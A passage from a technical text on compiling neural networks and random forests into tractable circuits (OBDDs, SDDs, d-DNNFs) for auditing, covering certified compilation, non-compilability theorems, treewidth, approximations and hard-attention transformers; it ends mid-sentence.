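The program reads a neuron's inputs in a fixed order and keeps a running total. Two partial profiles can share an OBDD node if their totals lead to the same decisions whatever the remaining inputs are. After i of n inputs there are at most 2ⁱ totals. The other n − i inputs can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ different amounts, so the totals fall into at most 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ + 1 groups that behave differently. The diagram is therefore narrow at the top and bottom and widest in the middle, and it has at most a constant multiple of 2ⁿᐟ² nodes. For 9 inputs, 2ⁿᐟ² is about 23, but for 256 inputs it is more than 10³⁸.

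If the weights and threshold are integers, the number of possible totals gives a better bound. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The OBDD then has at most about nW nodes, and the program can build it in time proportional to nW.

To handle real weights, the program multiplies them by a power of ten and drops the remaining decimals. Multiplying the example neuron's numbers by 10 gives 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, which still accepts the same four inputs. Dropping the decimals without multiplying gives A − C ≥ 0, which also accepts 000 and 101. Each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger. For 256 weights between −1 and 1, ignoring the threshold, nW is up to about 660,000 with one digit and 6.6 billion with five.

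No method can compile every neuron into an OBDD quickly unless P = NP, because a minimal OBDD shows immediately whether a feature ever matters, and deciding this for a linear classifier with large weights is NP-complete.

Shi and colleagues tried the integer method on single neurons that distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. For the digits 0 and 1, they trained ten neurons from different starting points. The average accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits of precision, the compiler ran out of memory on all ten neurons.

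### Joining the neurons

Connecting the neurons' circuits is easy, but the result usually lacks the structure that makes queries fast. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, one for each version of the loan classifier, and its output neuron fires when version 1 approves and version 2 does not. The output is then an and-gate whose two branches share all three features, so it is not decomposable.

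The program restores the structure by building an SDD for every gate, from the inputs to the output. It negates the SDD for version 2, conjoins the result with the SDD for version 1, and gets "A and not B and not C", which describes applicant 100.

Joining two SDDs of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t, but a sequence of joins can take exponential time. For ten circuits of size 100, the product of the sizes is 10²⁰. Real circuits often stay far below this limit because the program merges equivalent parts while joining them.

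Intermediate circuits can be huge even if the final one is tiny. For example, a network could have one hidden neuron for each edge of an expander graph, with each neuron firing if at least one of the two features at its edge's ends is 1. Another hidden neuron fires only if all features are 0, and the output neuron fires only if all the hidden neurons do. No input can make them all fire, so the final SDD is the single leaf "reject". But if the program joins all the edge neurons first, it has to build an SDD for their combined formula, and every DNNF for that formula is exponentially large. If it starts with the "all features are 0" neuron, it reaches "reject" after one more join.

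*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) notes that multiplying tensor trains exactly can also cause exponential growth, even though they are strictly more succinct than OBDDs. As an alternative, it describes a compiler by Dierckx and colleagues that lists accepted inputs up to a fixed budget and produces circuits that give a lower and an upper bound. An auditor could use these bounds if exact compilation runs out of memory.

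A compiler can also work from the top down, as Huang and Darwiche (2007) explain in *The Language of Search*. It picks a variable, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process on the two simplified formulas. If a formula splits into parts that share no variables, the compiler handles each part separately. The record of the search is a circuit in which each choice of variable is a decision node and each split is a decomposable and-gate. The circuit is an OBDD if the compiler uses a fixed variable order and never splits a formula.

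A top-down search finds the contradiction in the expander example immediately, because "all features are 0" fixes every input. But it can take exponential time on other formulas whose final circuit is small. It also usually starts from a CNF, so the auditor has to write the network as clauses with an extra variable for each neuron.

*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* spreads this work over several computers. A coordinating program divides the inputs into non-overlapping cases, such as A = 0 and A = 1, and other machines each compile one case at a time. The circuits stay on these machines because together they may not fit in one computer's memory. To count accepted inputs, each machine counts its own share and the coordinator adds the counts. This makes more memory available, but the circuits can still grow exponentially.

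### The digit networks of 2020

Shi and colleagues compiled complete networks for the same kind of digit images. They trained each network with smooth sigmoid activations and then replaced the sigmoids with step functions. A 3 × 3 filter moves across the image two pixels at a time and produces a 7 × 7 grid. A 2 × 2 filter reduces this to a 3 × 3 grid, and one output neuron reads the result. Although the image has 256 pixels, no neuron reads more than nine inputs, so the exact method was fast enough without rounding any weights.

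A network that distinguishes 0 from 1 had a test accuracy of 98.74%, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient reason was three white pixels. If those three pixels are white, the network outputs "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. Shi and colleagues used this fact to draw an image that looks like a 1 but that the network classifies as a 0.

The SDD also showed which pixels have no effect on the network's decision. Many are at the right and bottom edges, which the filters do not reach. Another block is closer to the middle, and only one neuron in the second layer depends on it. That neuron's output never changes the decision.

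They then trained two networks with the same design, but different starting weights, to distinguish 1 from 2:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness over all possible images | 11.77 pixels | 3.62 pixels |
| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 pixels | 2.61 pixels |
| Greatest robustness of any image | 27 pixels | 13 pixels |

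The networks differ by only 1.25 percentage points in accuracy, but network 1's average robustness over all images is more than three times network 2's. Computing this average requires counting over all 2²⁵⁶ images, so a test set alone could not have given it. But nearly all of those images look like random noise. On test images, the two networks' averages are much closer, and network 1's is less than half its average over all images. An auditor who cares about real digits should rely on the test-image averages, which need only one robustness query per image.

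Shi and colleagues compare their result with 2019 work by Baluta and colleagues, who estimated robustness by approximate counting on 10-by-10-pixel images. Exact compilation worked on somewhat larger images, although the networks were small even for 2020.

### Random forests in 2026

The largest exact compilations of learned classifiers from 2025 and 2026 appear to be of random forests. No neural network of comparable size seems to have followed the digit networks in those years. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) turn each tree into a circuit for its vote, then combine the votes with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that sorts any list. When votes are 0 or 1, a comparator needs only an or-gate to output the larger value and an and-gate to output the smaller. After sorting, the k-th output is 1 exactly when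 at least k trees vote "yes". Version 1 of the loan classifier is the second output when the three votes are "income", "savings" and "no default".

This step works for large forests. With 1,000 trees per forest, the largest result had 3,837,629 nodes and took 323.9 seconds to produce. But the result is an unrestricted NNF circuit, which supports none of the eight queries efficiently.

Ji and Darwiche therefore also replace each gate with an operation on decision graphs that rules out contradictory tests on a path. With yes/no features, this amounts to building FBDDs. The output is much more useful, but it takes longer to build and can be far larger. The table gives averages per class:

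| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes in forest | Nodes in decision graph | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 25 | 403 | 1,506,962 | 55 minutes |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 270 | 581,795 | 8 minutes |
| Thyroid | 21 | 100 | 2,092 | 220,347 | 37 minutes |
| Banknote | 4 | 100 | 1,996 | 1,783 | 14 seconds |
| M-of-n | 10 | 100 | 2,904 | 22 | 0.5 seconds |

The size of a forest doesn't reliably predict the size of the compiled graph. The wine forest grows by a factor of more than 3,000 when compiled, while the M-of-n forest shrinks from 2,904 nodes to 22 because its trees together compute a simple function. An auditor therefore usually has to try compiling a forest to find out whether it will work.

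The size of the graph does not predict very well how long later questions take to answer either. The thyroid forest took more than four times as long to compile as the ionosphere forest, but listing all sufficient reasons for one decision took 0.03 seconds on average for thyroid and 77 seconds for ionosphere, because an ionosphere decision had 761 sufficient reasons on average. The graphs also showed that the tested decisions were fragile, with an average robustness below two features on all 19 datasets.

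### One compilation or many solver calls

An auditor with only a few questions can put each one to a solver instead. The solver takes the network or forest as a set of constraints, with another constraint for the question, such as "the applicant has income and savings, and the classifier rejects". Any solution it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, income and savings guarantee approval. The solver doesn't build a circuit for the whole function, so it can often handle classifiers that are too large to compile. Ji and Darwiche acknowledge that solver-based methods can explain forests with more trees than their own method can.

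A solver call can still be slow. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether a binarised network ever outputs +1 is NP-complete. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) aims to make such calls faster by adding constraints that follow from the original ones. These constraints are comparatively easy to find because the method looks at one layer at a time.

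The earlier break-even formula applies here too. Compilation is faster once the number of questions exceeds K / (r − q), where K is the compilation time, q is the time for a query on the circuit and r is now the time for a solver call.

In a hypothetical example, compilation takes 10 hours, a solver call takes 20 seconds and a circuit query takes 0.01 seconds. Each circuit query saves 19.99 seconds, so compiling takes less total time from about the 1,801st question (36,000 / 19.99). Finding one sufficient reason for an image with 256 pixels takes 256 questions, so the auditor reaches that point while explaining the eighth image.

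The calculation assumes that the compilation succeeds. If it has only a 50% chance of finishing, and a failed attempt also takes 10 hours, the auditor needs twice as many questions, about 3,602, for the attempt to save time on average.

Many exact counters search a formula the same way as a top-down compiler and differ mainly in returning a number instead of a circuit. One count therefore takes about as long as one compilation, and compiling saves time from the second count onwards. An auditor who wants approval rates for 20 groups can keep the circuit from the first count and reuse it for the rest.

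### Why a compiled circuit is hard to check

Compilers are complicated programs and can contain errors. An auditor can easily confirm some answers without trusting the compiler. If the circuit shows that the classifier approves applicant 100 and rejects applicant 101, the auditor can run the deployed classifier on both. But a count, or a claim that no applicant has some property, is reliable only if the whole circuit is correct.

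Suppose the compiler receives version 1 as the CNF "(A or B) and (A or not C) and (B or not C)". To check the circuit it returns, the auditor has to establish two things:

- **Every input that the circuit accepts satisfies the formula.** This is easy on a DNNF, because the auditor can test each clause of the formula with a clausal entailment query.
- **The circuit accepts every input that satisfies the formula.** This is hard. *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* (2019) proves that it is coNP-complete to check for decision-DNNFs. If the compiler returns the single leaf "reject", for example, the auditor has to prove that the formula accepts nobody, which means solving a satisfiability problem.

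The easy check alone can miss serious errors. If a faulty compiler returned a circuit for version 2, the circuit would pass, because version 2 entails all three clauses. But this circuit rejects applicant 100, whom the lender's classifier approves.

The randomized equivalence test doesn't solve the problem, because both of its inputs must be d-DNNFs and the original formula usually isn't one. The test can compare the outputs of two compilers, but both compilers may have been given the same incorrect formula.

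The auditor also has to know that the circuit has the properties its language requires. Decomposability is easy to check by listing the variables below each branch of an and-gate. Checking determinism is coNP-complete in general. Proving that no input satisfies both branches of an or-gate is hard even when the branches are OBDDs, if their variable orders differ. Decision nodes avoid this difficulty because their two branches require opposite values of the same variable.

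An error in determinism may not be obvious from the answers. The wrong count of 6 for version 1's three-term formula is still a possible count out of 8, so the auditor could not tell from the number alone that it was wrong.

### Circuits with proofs

A certified compiler produces a proof along with the circuit. The proof can take a long time to find, but a much simpler program can check it, and the auditor has to trust only that program.

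One kind of proof gives a reason for every rejection. *Knowledge compilation languages as proof systems* labels each "reject" leaf with a clause that every path to the leaf must violate. In a decision tree for version 1, the path with neither income nor savings violates "A or B". The path with savings, no income and a default violates "A or not C". The path with income, no savings and a default violates "B or not C". If every label is a clause of the original formula, the circuit cannot reject an input that the formula accepts. A program can check the labels in polynomial time.

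The labels can make the circuit larger. In the minimal OBDD for version 1, the last two of these paths go through the same node and reach the same leaf. The only literal both paths violate is "not C", which is not a valid reason for rejection because version 1 approves 111. The compiler therefore has to keep separate copies of the node to give each path its own label.

Capelli, Lagniez and Marquis developed a certifying version of the compiler D4. It annotates the circuit to connect it to the original clauses, and writes the clauses it derived during the search to a separate file. One program checks the file and another checks the circuit.

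*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fool these checks. The program that checks the clause file accepted any new clause that kept the formula satisfiable, even if the clause excluded some solutions. For example, "x₁ or x₃" is true for six of the eight combinations of three variables. The program would let a compiler add "x₂ or not x₃", which leaves only four. A faulty or malicious compiler could then return a circuit for the smaller set and pass every check. Bryant and colleagues confirmed this on the software itself and added an option that makes the checking program accept only clauses implied by the earlier ones.

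Their own system, CPOG, gives each gate a name and proves three things about the circuit. Take the d-DNNF for version 1, with these gates:

- G₁ = B or (not B and not C)
- G₂ = A and G₁
- G₃ = not A and B and not C
- Output = G₂ or G₃

1. **The branches of each or-gate exclude each other.** G₂ requires A = 1 and G₃ requires A = 0. In G₁, one branch requires B = 1 and the other B = 0.
2. **The formula implies the circuit.** If A = 1 and B = 0, the clause "B or not C" forces C = 0, so G₁ is true. G₁ is also true if B = 1, so G₂ is true whenever A = 1. If A = 0, the other two clauses force B = 1 and C = 0, so G₃ is true.
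3. **The circuit implies the formula.** If "A or B" is false, then A = 0 makes G₂ false and B = 0 makes G₃ false, so the output is false. The same kind of argument works for the other two clauses.

The proof lists the earlier clauses that each step uses. The checker assumes the opposite of the new clause and goes through this list, setting one more value each time, until it reaches a contradiction. It never searches, so checking is fast relative to the length of the proof. If the compiler had returned version 2 by mistake, applicant 100 would have prevented it from completing the second part.

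The rules for such proofs are easy to get wrong. Bryant and colleagues found that the proof for an or-gate must use only the definitions of the gates. If it could also use clauses from the original formula, a false certificate could pass. They discovered this while using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove their own checker correct.

Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, found further errors in the CPOG software. A faster checker without a correctness proof reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates, and they fixed the error by changing one line. The checker with the proof relied on two unproved lemmas, which they proved directly.

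Their tool turns a certified count into a theorem in Lean. It succeeded on 96 of 180 formulas from a 2022 competition, or 104 with a longer time limit, and the largest certificate was 33.9 GB. Almost all the failures happened while compiling the formula or generating the certificate. For the 96 formulas, the compiler took a median of 3.5 seconds, generating the certificate took about 30 seconds, and running Lean took about 16 seconds. An auditor who wants a certificate should add these times to K when deciding whether to compile.

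Solvers can also produce proofs of their answers. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that tools in the annual neural network verification competition have repeatedly given wrong answers. The paper's method produces a checkable proof with each answer about a binarised network, including answers to counting questions.

### What the certificate leaves unproved

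A certificate proves that the circuit is equivalent to the formula the compiler received, but not that this formula describes the deployed classifier.

A program that encodes the classifier as clauses can swap two features or reverse the sign of a weight. The certificate would still be valid, but for a different classifier. Fichte and Szeider require the user to prove in Lean that the encoding is correct. For Latin squares, grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column, the encoding and related proofs took 983 lines. An auditor would need a similar proof for the network's layers and weights, and would also have to confirm that the lender's server runs the same file.

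Computers usually round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a decision. Suppose a neuron has weights −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, all its inputs are 1, and it fires if the sum is at least −0.6. In exact arithmetic it fires. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding the weights in this order gives −0.6000000000000001, so it does not fire. Adding them in the opposite order gives −0.6, so it fires. A formula based on exact arithmetic is therefore correct for only one of these orders. To be certain that the formula matches the deployed neuron, the auditor has to encode the rounding as well, or show that no possible sum is close enough to the threshold for rounding to matter.

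Deliberately changing the network before compiling it can cause the same kind of gap. If a lender deploys the network with sigmoid activations but the auditor compiles a version with step activations, or keeps only two digits of each weight, the two versions may disagree on some applicants.

**Discretisation.** Numeric features must be reduced to a finite set of values before a program can compile the classifier. For decision trees and forests, this loses no information the classifier uses, because the trees only compare each feature with fixed thresholds. In Darwiche's tree for age and body mass index, 12 combinations of ranges cover every person. Forests can need many more ranges, and Darwiche mentions some with thousands for a single feature.

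A neural network with numeric inputs can change its decision within any range the auditor chooses. If the auditor puts all incomes from 30,000 to 50,000 into one range, the circuit gives the same decision for all of them, but the network may approve an applicant with 45,000 and reject one with 35,000. The digit circuits have the same limit. They describe decisions on black-and-white images, so they can't be used to prove anything about a network that takes greyscale images.

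## Questions that no small compilation can answer

Each lower bound so far concerns a particular language. For example, some short CNFs have no small DNNF, which leaves open whether another language could give every CNF a small form with fast answers. Kautz and Selman (1996), in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, gave strong evidence that no language can, whatever data structure it uses and however long compilation takes. Darwiche and Marquis also credit Cadoli and Donini with this result. Here, "small" means polynomial in the size of the original formula, and "fast" means that clausal entailment can be decided in polynomial time from the compiled form.

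For a classifier, a clausal entailment query checks whether it could approve anyone with a given partial profile. Version 1 of the loan classifier entails "income or savings" because it approves nobody who lacks both.

### One formula for every 3-SAT instance

3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for CNFs whose clauses each have three literals, and it is NP-complete. The proof builds a single formula that contains every 3-SAT instance over n features:

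1. List every clause that uses three different features. For n = 10, there are 120 ways to choose the features and 8 ways to negate them, which gives 960 clauses. (Kautz and Selman allow any three of the 20 literals and get 1,140 clauses, but 180 of these contain a feature and its negation, so they are always true.)
2. Give each clause Cᵢ a new switch variable sᵢ, and replace the clause with "not sᵢ or Cᵢ". When the switch is on, Cᵢ must hold. When it is off, the new clause is true anyway.
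3. Join all the new clauses with "and". For n = 10, this "switch formula" has 970 variables.
4. To encode a 3-SAT instance, turn on the switches of its clauses and leave the other switches open.

The instance is satisfiable exactly when the switch formula accepts some input with those switches on. Any such input satisfies every clause of the instance. Conversely, if some feature values satisfy the instance, the switch formula accepts those values with these switches on and all others off. An instance made up of clauses 3, 17 and 40 is therefore unsatisfiable exactly when the switch formula entails "not s₃ or not s₁₇ or not s₄₀".

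The same construction with two-literal clauses over A, B and C has 12 switches. Turning on "A or B", "A or not C" and "B or not C" gives version 1. Turning on "A or B", "not A or B" and "A or not C" gives version 2, because the first two clauses together require savings.

The switch formula depends only on n. For n = 10, its switches select among 2⁹⁶⁰ (about 10²⁸⁹) instances. A compiler would process the formula once for each n, and every instance of that size would then take a single query. The formula's size grows roughly as n³, so a compiled form that is polynomial in the size of the formula is also polynomial in n.

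### P/poly and the polynomial hierarchy

Such a compiled form would put NP inside P/poly, a class larger than P. It would not immediately prove that P = NP, because producing it might take any amount of time. A problem is in P/poly if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it with the help of an "advice" string. The advice must have polynomial length and be the same for all inputs of the same length. Here the compiled switch formula would be the advice.

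P/poly even contains problems that no computer can solve. In Kautz and Selman's example, the answer for every input of length n is "yes" if the n-th program in some list halts on all its inputs, and "no" otherwise. One bit of advice per length is enough, but no program can compute all these bits.

The polynomial hierarchy classifies questions by how often they alternate between "there exists" and "for every". NP, on the first level, contains questions about whether something exists that passes a fast check. A question on the second level is whether there exists a set of at most k feature values such that the model approves every applicant who has them. Each further level adds one alternation.

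Arteche Echeverría (2022) completes the argument in *Parameterized Compilability* with Karp and Lipton's theorem that if NP is contained in P/poly, the whole hierarchy collapses to its second level. The proof starts with a question of the form "for every x, does there exist a y that passes a fast check?" If NP were in P/poly, a single small circuit could find a suitable y for each x that has one. The question would then be equivalent to "does there exist a small circuit that finds a suitable y for every x?", which puts "there exists" first. Swapping the order this way shortens any longer chain of "for every" and "there exists" to two steps.

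Most researchers consider this collapse very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. Kautz and Selman also prove a converse. If NP is in P/poly, small forms with fast answers always exist, because a compiler can combine the original formula with a small circuit for satisfiability. An unconditional proof that some formulas have no such form would therefore prove that P and NP differ. The lower bounds for DNNFs can be proved without showing that P and NP differ, because they concern only one language.

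### Forests and neural networks

The theorem also applies to trained classifiers, because CNFs can be converted into random forests. For n = 10, the switch formula becomes a forest of 1,919 trees, of which 960 test one clause each and 959 always vote "no". Suppose every forest had a polynomial-size form that let us quickly check whether the forest could approve anyone with a given partial profile. Compiling the switch forest for each n would then put 3-SAT in P/poly. So unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no language has such forms for all forests. The same holds for boosted trees and both kinds of neural network that de Colnet and Marquis study, because forests can be translated into all of them in polynomial time.

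Several other audit questions are just as hard to prepare for:

- **Guarantees.** A partial profile guarantees rejection exactly when the forest could approve nobody who fits it. Swapping every tree's votes gives the same result for guaranteed approval. The forest has an odd number of trees, so there are no ties.
- **Approval rates.** The rate for a group defined by a partial profile is zero exactly when the forest could approve nobody in it.
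- **Nearest counterfactuals.** Give each clause n + 1 switches instead of one, so that each switch alone can enforce the clause. Take an applicant who has all the switches for the chosen clauses on and all the others off. After at most n changes, at least one switch for every chosen clause is still on. The applicant can therefore reach approval within n changes exactly when the 3-SAT instance is satisfiable.

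### Which questions preprocessing helps with

*Preprocessing of intractable problems* (Cadoli, Donini and colleagues, 2002) introduced complexity classes for problems of this kind. Marquis (2015) explains them by dividing each question into a fixed part F, which is available offline, and a varying part V, which arrives later. A problem is in the class comp-P if each F has a compiled form of polynomial size from which an algorithm can answer the question for any V in polynomial time. The class nu-comp-P ("nu" stands for "non-uniform") also lets the compiled form depend on the length of V. Replacing P with coNP, for example, gives comp-coNP and nu-comp-coNP.

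These definitions don't require the compilation to be computable. This makes negative results stronger, because they also rule out compilations that no algorithm could produce. For positive results, *Parameter Compilation* (2015) requires the compilation to be computable, since nobody could use one that isn't.

Ordinary translations between problems can obscure how much computation preprocessing requires. For example, an auditor can test whether version 1 entails version 2 by checking the consistency of "version 1 and not version 2", and a compiler could store the answer for that circuit in a single bit. But if version 2 arrives later, the auditor can't build the circuit offline. *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (2011) therefore defines translations in which the new fixed part may depend on the varying part's length but not on its content. The switch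 formula follows this rule because the 3-SAT instance affects only the query.

The table applies this division to audits of forests. A "hierarchy" entry means that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, not every forest can be compiled into a polynomial-size form that allows fast answers.

| Question | What arrives later | Effect of preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| How many profiles does the forest approve? | Nothing | One stored number |
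| Does this feature ever matter? | A feature | n stored answers |
| Does everyone it approves have all these values? | A list of values | 2n stored answers |
| Could it approve anyone with this partial profile? | A partial profile | Hierarchy |
| What is this group's approval rate? | A partial profile | Hierarchy |
| Would at most k changes lead to approval? | An applicant and k | Hierarchy |
| Does the new version approve everyone whom the old one approved? | The new version | No small form unless P = NP |

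For the third question, Arteche Echeverría describes a table that records, for each feature, whether the function entails the feature and whether it entails the feature's negation. For version 2 of the loan classifier, only "savings" gets a "yes". An auditor can later look up the entries for savings and income to find that not everyone approved has both.

The last question is hard for a simpler reason. If the old forest approves everyone, compiling it doesn't help, because the auditor still has to find out whether the new forest also approves everyone, which is coNP-complete. Arteche Echeverría uses the same argument to show that the corresponding problem for general formulas is complete for a version of comp-coNP. Clausal entailment is complete for nu-comp-coNP, and Marquis notes that its completeness for comp-coNP is unlikely because it would imply P = NP.

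*On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking* (2010) applies the compilability classes to a related task, checking whether a system that changes over time meets a specification.

### One classifier or a growing family

The theorem describes how compiled forms grow across a family of classifiers, but it gives no minimum size for any particular classifier. For n = 10, a program can answer any of the 3-SAT queries by trying all 1,024 combinations of the ten features, even though the forest has 970 inputs. For n = 300, trying every combination is impossible, but the forest would have about 71 million trees. Marquis points out that a real application is a specific instance or a finite set of instances, so compilation can be useful in practice even when the general problem is not compilable.

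"Small" also has a technical meaning here, which is that the size is bounded by a polynomial in the number of features, n. A form of size n¹⁰ would count as small, although for 256 features that is about 10²⁴. The theorem does not rule out forms that grow slightly faster than any polynomial, and some of those might be usable for moderate n.

Many questions are easy to answer even on the switch formula. If a query switches on seven clauses or fewer, some input always satisfies them, because each clause rules out only one eighth of all combinations of feature values.

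Worst cases matter more when a developer wants to avoid scrutiny, because the developer could build a hard formula into a classifier and activate it only for a rare combination of features. The classifier would then behave normally on almost all real applicants, but an auditor might be unable to compile it.

### Questions known in advance

An auditor who knows all the questions in advance can compute the answers offline and store them. The answers to a million yes/no questions fit in a million bits, however complicated the classifier is. The theorem applies only if the compiled form must answer any question that might arrive later.

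A table can also cover every short partial profile. With 256 features, there are 131,073 partial profiles that fix at most two features and about 22 million that fix at most three. If each entry took a 20-second solver call, one computer would need about 14 years to fill the three-feature table. A table of profiles that fix up to ten features would need about 3 × 10²⁰ entries.

The exponent in these numbers grows with the length of the profiles. *Positive and Negative Results for Parameterized Compilability* (Bova, de Haan and colleagues, 2016) proves that, under a less familiar complexity assumption, no compilation of clausal entailment can avoid this growth.

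Questions about profiles that leave only a few features open are easy too. With 20 open features, a program can run the classifier on all roughly one million completions without compiling anything. The hard questions are therefore about profiles with many fixed features and many open ones.

### Treewidth

Treewidth helps identify formulas that compile well. A tree decomposition of a graph arranges overlapping groups of its vertices in a tree. For every edge, some group must contain both ends, and the groups that contain a given vertex must form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest group minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree with at least one edge has treewidth 1, while a graph that connects every pair of its n vertices has treewidth n − 1.

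Amarilli and colleagues show how to turn a circuit of treewidth k into a structured d-DNNF in time linear in the circuit's size and exponential in k. They also prove that if a CNF has no negation, its clauses have bounded length, and each feature appears in a bounded number of clauses, then every DNNF for it has size exponential in its treewidth. This bound applies to every such formula, while the non-compilability theorem applies only to a specially constructed family. In the switch formula, every two features share a clause, so its treewidth is at least n − 1.

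A trained network's wiring can have high treewidth even if the function it computes has a much simpler description. If 100 inputs all connect to 100 neurons, the wiring has a treewidth of at least 100, so a bound exponential in treewidth is useless. Local connections, like those in the digit networks, help keep treewidth low.

Bova and colleagues consider the lowest treewidth among all CNFs equivalent to a given one. They measure treewidth on the graph that connects each feature to the clauses it appears in. If this minimum is k, the function has a DNNF of size at most proportional to 3ᵏn, even if the original formula has a much higher treewidth.

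Preprocessing matters here because questions about the original formula can be hard even when k = 1. Adding a new feature x to every clause of any CNF gives a formula that is equivalent to the single literal x if the CNF is unsatisfiable. That literal has a tiny compiled form, but recognising the equivalence requires proving that the CNF is unsatisfiable.

A program can look for a simpler equivalent formula by finding features that must have the same value in every accepted input and fixing them to that value. Bova and colleagues tried this on formulas from practical settings. On one with 8,564 variables, fixing these features reduced the estimated treewidth k from 85 to 12, which lowers 3ᵏ from about 4 × 10⁴⁰ to 531,441. On another with 920 variables, the estimate fell only from 236 to 220. These formulas did not come from trained classifiers, and the estimates are upper bounds from heuristics.

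### Compiling an approximation

If a classifier has no small exact form, an auditor can instead compile two approximations, one stricter than the classifier and one looser. Kautz and Selman build both from Horn clauses, which have at most one unnegated literal. Testing whether a set of Horn clauses entails another clause takes linear time.

In the CNF for version 1, "(A or B) and (A or not C) and (B or not C)", only "A or B" is not a Horn clause. Replacing it with "B" gives version 2, which is stricter than version 1. Dropping it gives a looser function that accepts everyone whom version 1 approves and also applicant 000. The auditor can use the two functions as follows:

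| Could version 1 approve anyone with… | Stricter function | Looser function | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| savings? | accepts someone | accepts someone | yes |
| no savings and a default? | accepts nobody | accepts nobody | no |
| no income and no savings? | accepts nobody | accepts 000 | unknown, so ask a solver |

The bounds never give a wrong answer, but they leave some questions for the solver. Kautz and Selman tested a simpler version, in which each bound is a list of fixed feature values, on hard random CNFs with 200 features. By their calculation, the bounds answer 83% of random queries about clauses with two literals. Computing the bounds took about 65 minutes. Answering 1,000 queries then took 55 seconds, including solver calls for queries the bounds couldn't answer, while the solver alone took 12,962 seconds. By the break-even formula, the bounds saved time after about 300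 queries. Solvers have become much faster since 1996, so the break-even point would be different today.

The theorem also applies to some approximations. Kautz and Selman originally proved it for the tightest function that Horn clauses can express and that is true whenever the original function is true. This approximation answers every Horn clause query correctly. The queries in the 3-SAT proof contain only negated switches, so they are Horn clauses and the same argument applies. For some classifiers, an auditor therefore has to accept bounds that leave more questions unanswered.

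### Does training produce compilable functions?

No general result appears to show whether training tends to produce functions that compile well. The forests compiled by Ji and Darwiche give mixed evidence, since the M-of-n forest shrank while the wine forest grew enormously. A classifier's design does not determine the size of its compiled form, as the networks for the digits 1 and 2 showed. Published sizes may make compilation look easier than it is, because a compiler that runs out of memory produces no circuit to measure.

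Training can favour simple functions when the data follow a simple rule, as the M-of-n forest suggests. But an exact compiled form must reproduce the classifier's decisions on every possible input, and training data cover only a tiny fraction of these. A network that follows a simple rule on real digits may still follow a very complicated one on the noise that makes up nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

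## Transformers and inputs of unbounded length

The knowledge compilation map covers functions with a fixed list of yes/no features. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) that can have any length, so a Boolean description would need a separate function for each length. Theorists who study transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, therefore compare them with formalisms that describe sets of strings. Most of this work treats a transformer as a recogniser that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. The consistency query then becomes the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether the recogniser accepts any string.

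### Automata, temporal logic and recurrent networks

Suppose an AI agent keeps a log with three symbols, "approval", "payment" and "other", and every payment requires an approval logged since the previous payment.

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Three states are enough here: no approval pending, approval pending, and rule broken. To test emptiness, a program searches for a path from the starting state to an accepting one. If the strings have a fixed length, the program can give each position its own copy of the states. The result is an OBDD with three-valued features, so all eight queries are fast. Counting shows, for example, that 13 of the 27 possible logs of length three obey the rule.

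Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses the same rule as a formula. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators that refer to earlier and later positions. "X since Y" holds at a position if Y held at some earlier position and X held at every position in between. The log obeys the rule if "no payment since approval" holds at every payment. LTL is less expressive than automata, because no LTL formula can express the condition that a log has an even number of payments.

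A recurrent neural network (RNN) stores a list of numbers and updates them after each symbol. If it stores D numbers of k bits each, it has at most 2ᵏᴰ configurations, so an automaton with that many states can replace it. For 100 numbers of 8 bits, that is more than 10²⁴⁰ states.

### Hard attention

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) compares these three formalisms with a simplified transformer. The transformer turns each symbol into a vector. An attention layer then scores every pair of positions by taking a dot product of their transformed vectors. For each position, it linearly combines that position's vector with the vector from the highest-scoring position. A mask can restrict the choice to earlier or to later positions, and a fixed rule breaks ties in favour of the leftmost or rightmost candidate. Other layers replace negative numbers with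 0. The transformer accepts if a weighted sum of the last position's final vector is positive.

To check the payment rule, one layer attends only to earlier positions, scores approvals and payments 1 and everything else 0, and breaks ties in favor of the rightmost position. At each payment, it therefore copies the most recent approval or payment. The payment satisfies the rule if and only if the copied symbol is an approval. Another layer passes any violation on to the last position.

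Transformers in practice use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions, with more weight on those with higher scores. The simplified version uses "hard" attention, which picks a single position. The results below hold for fixed precision, where the number of bits per value does not grow with the length of the string.

### A small transformer that checks an enormous string

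Bergsträßer and colleagues build transformers that accept only extremely long strings. The strings describe a grid, row by row, and each cell starts with its column number in binary. With two-bit column numbers, a row looks like this, where each x stands for the contents of a cell:

00x#01x#10x#11x#

At each "#", one attention layer finds the previous "#" and checks that the column number has gone up by one, or has returned from 11 to 00. Another layer finds the cell in the same column of the previous row. For column numbers with bits b₁…b_N and c₁…c_N, its score is

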